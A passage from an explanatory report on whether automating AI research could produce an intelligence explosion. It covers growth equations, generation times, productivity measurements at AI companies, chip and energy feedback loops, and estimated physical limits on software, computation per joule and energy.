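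Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so his results show how often AI labour could sustain an explosion if nothing else ran short. He also divides efficiency growth by staff growth alone, although companies' compute was growing too. Accounting for both would make an explosion less likely.

Other simplifications could make his results too pessimistic. In his model, AI never automates research completely. If an AI system has better scientific judgement than any human, he models it only as a more efficient worker, but such a system might make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could.

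### The time between rounds

The growth equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI companies improve their systems in steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time each step takes, including designing an improvement, building it into a new system and putting that system to work. He shows that progress can become infinitely fast only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero, which he considers very unlikely.

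Large training runs can take three months or more, but in the accelerating case above, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes 12 days. The next table shows how that case changes if each round produces one doubling and takes at least a set minimum time.

| Minimum time for a round | First thousandfold gain | Next thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18 months | 5 weeks |
| one month | 19 months | 10 months |
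| three months | 32 months | 30 months |

If each doubling of efficiency takes at least one month, the first thousandfold gain is hardly delayed, but the sudden rise that would otherwise follow is prevented. Growth becomes exponential instead, with efficiency doubling every month. Ord thinks a real acceleration could well follow this pattern. Progress would speed up as AI takes over more of the research, continue at a high but steady rate, and then flatten as software approaches its limit.

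Companies may be able to avoid long training runs by continuing to improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or shorten them by training more efficiently. Ord notes that some improvement loops are very short. For example, an AI agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system and soon stops helping. Even with a fixed minimum time per round, growth could stay faster than exponential if each round produced a larger gain than the last.

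Ord stresses that progress could be dangerous without accelerating forever. If AI sped up research by a constant factor of ten, the world would make a decade of progress every year.

### Work that cannot happen in parallel

Some research problems have to be solved in order, so millions of researchers can't always work at the same time. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026) for the concern that the usual growth equations may fail when the amount of research labour becomes extremely large. Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve much faster growth. The equations also imply that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress.

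If a tenth of research time goes to steps that must happen one after another at today's speed, research would be only ten times faster even if unlimited AI labour finished everything else instantly. This is the speed-up in Chan and colleagues' calculation. AI systems that think faster than people could shorten some of these steps, but each step would still take as long as the hardware needs to run it.

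An acceleration could also stop early because AI helps with only part of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. If two processes each use half of a company's compute and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency nearly doubles and then stops improving. They expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result with little compute, as when it makes existing code run faster. New model designs are harder to check because someone has to train a model to see whether they work.

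### Measurements from AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for comparing models, and multiply three numbers:

- how much software efficiency grows for each 1% increase in research effort, which they put at about 1%
- how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the index
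- how strongly AI ability responds to more efficient software, which they put at about 6.5

Progress can accelerate without more people or chips only if the product is above 1, so one point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so they judge that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

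The same calculation works for other reported gains, although they don't all cover the same period.

| Measurement | Reported gain | Gain per index point, over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold | 2–4% |
| Anthropic's staff survey, 2026 | 4-fold | 9% |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8-fold | 14% |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | about 10-fold | 15% |

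All the reported gains are below the threshold, and they probably overstate the effect on research. The survey answers are self-reported, and Anthropic chose and published its own figures. Longer code isn't necessarily better, and an engineer who writes code eight times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of its research led by AI has similar problems. The company divided its work on AI models into 378 types of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli couldn't use the data because Anthropic published only totals. If 26% were the share of tasks that AI can perform in his model, even unlimited AI labour would only about double research output, well below the fourfold gain that staff reported. However, AI also helps with many tasks that people still lead.

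OpenAI says its staff use AI in almost every part of their work, but GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

Recent productivity gains may be higher than the average of 9% per point. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain over those four would be about 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gains have been growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

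Passing the threshold once would not guarantee an explosion. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule one out, because the returns may change later. Such measurements would still be useful evidence. The randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose could provide better data if some teams used the newest model and others used the previous one.

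## Whether AI can expand chip and energy supply

The software loop runs on whatever chips a company already has. AI could also enlarge the supply by designing better chips or building more chip plants and power plants. If it could do this quickly, a shortage of chips or electricity would matter only briefly.

### Better chips and more factories

Forethought describes two feedback loops of this kind. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips then run more capable AI systems, which design even better chips. Some of this research also improves manufacturing processes, so existing plants can produce more chips.

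In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and operate them. The additional chips train AI systems that design better robots. Chips need electricity, so the robots would have to build power plants too.

| Improvement | Main delay |
|---|---|
| Better software | about three months to train a new model, less for changes to an existing one |
| Better chip design for existing plants | weeks to start production, many months to make large numbers |
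| Better chipmaking machines | building the machines and installing them in plants |
| More chip plants | years |

Even a much better chip design would take time to raise the world's total AI compute. If all production switched in mid-2026 to a chip with twice the computing power, made from the same amount of silicon and memory, total compute would be about 30% larger at the end of 2026 than it would otherwise have been, and about 70% larger a year later. This assumes that deliveries are spread evenly over each year and, apart from the switch, keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

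Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, and finally chip production. AI companies have plenty of data on their own work, while much of the knowledge in chipmaking passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices. Chip research also needs physical experiments, and production needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

The slower loops may be more likely to sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of doing so by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. The return on thinking alone must be lower, because those inputs included laboratories and equipment. The percentages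 are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

The higher figure for production assumes that robots can build everything needed to make more robots. Twice as many robots could then build twice as much, and any improvement in their design would raise output further. Research doesn't scale as reliably. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing.

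But a strong loop can still be slow. If robots and factories took four years to double in number, production would grow only 19% a year, far more slowly than AI compute grows today. Forethought argues that the doubling time could eventually fall to days, since fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number in about a day. It concedes that chips may take longer to make than a fly's brain because they must be able to run any software.

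### AI in chip design so far

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but AI could do a larger share of the work. In the best-known example, Google reported in 2021 that a machine-learning system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Google has used the method in several generations of its TPU chips, though other chip designers have disputed Google's comparison of the method with existing tools.

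In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests code, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. It had also improved the scheduling of work in Google's data centres, which freed 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. That gain required no new chips, but it is small compared with the growth in the stock of AI compute, which tripled in a year.

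These results shorten or improve parts of the design stage. If AI cut the whole stage from twelve months to three, each new chip would arrive nine months earlier. At the current trend in performance per chip, that would be a one-time gain of about 1.4-fold. The plant would still need about 16 weeks to turn the design into finished chips.

AI doesn't shorten plant construction in either example, and chipmakers aren't planning as if it soon will. SK Hynix still expects its new memory plant to open in 2030. So far, AI has helped companies get more from existing factories but has had no clear effect on how quickly they build new ones.

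### How software and hardware research reinforce each other

Even if neither loop can sustain acceleration alone, the two together might. A simplified version of the growth equation shows why. Suppose the budget for chips is fixed, and AI's research effort depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power per dollar. Progress in both kinds of research then accelerates if:

(software returns × share automated) + (hardware returns × share automated) > 1

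With software returns of 0.8, fully automated software research falls short of the threshold of 1. If hardware returns are 5, automating just 5% of hardware research adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.05. The share AI would need to automate is probably higher, because the return of 5 includes the contribution of equipment as well as thinking.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a full economic model of this process. It includes a second kind of feedback, in which AI raises economic output and companies spend part of the extra income on chips and research. In the model, growth accelerates without limit if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Whether they do depends on the share of income that goes to workers, the returns to research in each field, and the share of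 tasks that AI has automated.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the four economists' summary for general readers, reports that the long-run growth rate doubles if AI automates 8% of tasks in every part of the economy, and growth becomes explosive at 13%. It also reports that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns have historically diminished more slowly in hardware than in other fields.

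In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can do that, but the result means that nothing in the equations stops growth from accelerating.

The low thresholds depend on the strong assumption that slow human work never holds back everything else. The main version of the model builds this in by using a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive at a lower elasticity if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

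The six-year figure leaves out bottlenecks from slow human work, and six years is only long enough to build one or two generations of chip plants. In their summary, the economists say that whether and how fast growth takes off will depend partly on physical constraints on building compute. They add that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach extreme growth.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with standard growth models. It explains that an economy can't normally turn its profits into more workers, but it could if AI did the work. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines build more machines, would greatly raise growth by itself, but automating research alone might not. If they are right, much of the economic effect depends on the slowest of the three loops.

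### Machines, permits and materials

An idea for a better chipmaking machine has no effect until someone builds the machine, ships it and installs it in a plant. Some improvements first require research on new materials. Chan and colleagues warn that even superhuman AI may not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance with regulations take time.

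Forethought replies that AI will speed up the quickest steps first, and that the resulting progress will then shorten the slower ones. It also thinks the slowest kinds of research, such as basic materials science, contribute only a small part of the progress in chips. This argument is reasonable for chip improvements that can be made in existing plants. It is weaker for new plants and power lines, because companies already have strong incentives to build these faster but still wait years for turbines and grid connections.

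Some of these delays come from poor planning, which AI might improve. For example, it might help engineers work out which existing power lines have spare capacity, but grid companies and regulators would still have to approve any changes.

AI can prepare a permit application much faster than an official or a court can settle a dispute about it. But a company can move to a country with looser rules, which is why Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger role if AI progress comes to depend on rapid industrial growth.

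Robots could relieve a shortage of construction workers, but manufacturers must build the robots first. If the world needed a million construction robots, made 100,000 in the first year and doubled its output every year, it would have enough after about three and a half years. Robots also contain processors and memory, so robot makers would at first compete with data centres for scarce parts.

These objections mostly concern the next few years, when supply will depend mostly on plants and power lines already under construction. They don't show that the delays are permanent. If robots became capable and cheap, they could build many sites at once, and supply could grow much faster even if each site took as long as before.

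### How far each factor could rise

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate how much improvement is physically possible. They call the work a rough research note and set aside regulation and other human obstacles.

| Factor | Possible increase, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 (12 in a later version) |
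| Chip technology, current approach | about 2 |
| Chip technology, up to the thermodynamic limit | about 6 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | about 14 |

#### Software

The software estimate compares AI with human learning. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in 30 years. The note assumes that training a future model as capable as a person will take 10^29 operations, so matching the efficiency of human learning would cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 100,000.

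The note then adds 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. Such improvements seem possible because people spend only a small part of their lives studying, and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that if the rules for balancing model size and data apply to brains, a brain should learn from about 10,000 times more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

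Forethought's later report, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, puts the gain beyond the brain at about seven orders of magnitude. Its tables therefore give a total of 12, although its summary still gives 13. This tenfold difference is small compared with the range of 9 to 17, which spans a factor of 100 million.

The 4 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has measured how efficiently an ideal learner could learn. Even the first five orders are uncertain, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary and the comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual started learning.

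The note's figure of 10^29 operations was a guess at the training compute of a model called GPT-6, on the assumption that it would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2. OpenAI has since released a model with that name. If training compute grew at the usual rate of 4.5-fold a year after GPT-4, training GPT-6 took roughly 10^28 operations. If a model trained with that much compute fully matched human experts, its learning would be only four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

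The software estimate also covers only training. The work on language models implies that halving the compute needed to run a model takes four times the effective training compute. If so, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude in training efficiency would allow only about six orders of magnitude more AI researchers to run on the same chips.

#### Computation per joule

The estimate for chip technology uses the Landauer limit. At room temperature, one joule is enough to erase a bit at most about 3 × 10^20 times. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result loses eight bits, and Davidson and colleagues allow ten to cover the steps in between:

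3 × 10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

By one estimate, current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule and could improve three-million-fold, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, before reaching the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The physics is well established, but the number of erasures per operation is a rough guess, and engineers may not be able to build a useful computer that comes close to the limit. Today's transistor technology allows only about a 200-fold improvement, so the other four orders of magnitude or so would have to come from something new. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the Landauer limit.

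*Photons = Tokens* puts current practice 19 orders of magnitude from the same limit, probably because it counts tokens instead of operations. A token from a model like GPT-5 takes 100–600 billion operations, or roughly 10^12 to 10^13 erasures, which explains almost all of the difference. To gain the extra 13 orders of magnitude, developers would have to produce tokens with almost no arithmetic, which would be a software improvement.

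#### Chip production

The production estimate measures how much energy the chips could use. Davidson and colleagues start from data centres' 1–1.5% share of the world's electricity and assume that AI uses 10–20% of that, or 0.1–0.3% of the total. They suggest that AI's share could grow 100-fold, to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could increase the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these changes would increase the energy available to AI about 300,000-fold.

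AI has already used some of this room for growth. If AI computing now draws 30 GW all year, it uses about 0.8% of the world's electricity, and its share can grow only 12- to 36-fold before reaching 10–30%.

The 3,000-fold increase in energy is the weakest step. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, so the increase would require 60,000 terawatts. That is about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and more than the sunlight that falls on its land. Solar panels that covered 1% of the world's land and converted a fifth of the sunlight hitting them would produce about 15 times as much electricity as the world uses today. With 10–30% of that supply, AI could use 180 to 540 times as much electricity as it does now.

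### Would energy or software run out first?

The next table shows how long each factor would take to reach its limit at a constant growth rate. For software, it uses the central estimate of 2.5-fold a year. For chips, it uses the 40% yearly improvement in computation per watt. For electricity, it uses the 25% yearly growth that the International Energy Agency expects in AI-focused data centres until 2030.

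| Limit | Remaining increase | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Software, low estimate | 1 billion-fold | 23 |
| Software, later Forethought estimate | 1 trillion-fold | 30 |
| Computation per joule, current chip technology | 200-fold | 16 |
| Computation per joule, Landauer limit | 3 million-fold | 44 |
| AI uses 10–30% of today's electricity supply | 12- to 36-fold | 11–16 |
| AI uses 10–30% after solar panels cover 1% of land | 180- to 540-fold | 23–28 |
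| Forethought's limit for energy on Earth | 300,000-fold | 57 |

Trends are unlikely to stay constant for decades, but the table shows which assumptions matter. If the sunlight reaching Earth is the only limit on energy, software improvements reach their limit before energy does. They reach it even sooner if the software loop accelerates, because efficiency could then rise a thousandfold within a few years while electricity use hardly changed.

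Energy would run out first only if software kept improving at roughly its present pace, with its limit still about as far away as Forethought estimates. The world would also have to stop expanding AI's power supply long before it ran out of sunlight, for example because people objected to giving AI more than a third of their electricity or covering more land with solar panels. And chips would have to stop becoming more energy-efficient.

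All of this could happen. After 16 years at the rates in the table, AI would use about a third of today's electricity supply, and current chip technology would have reached its limit. Total compute would be about 7,000 times larger than now, while only about half of the 12 orders of magnitude of possible software improvement would have been made.

If the returns to research effort on fixed hardware were below 1 at that point, energy would limit progress even though software could still improve a lot.
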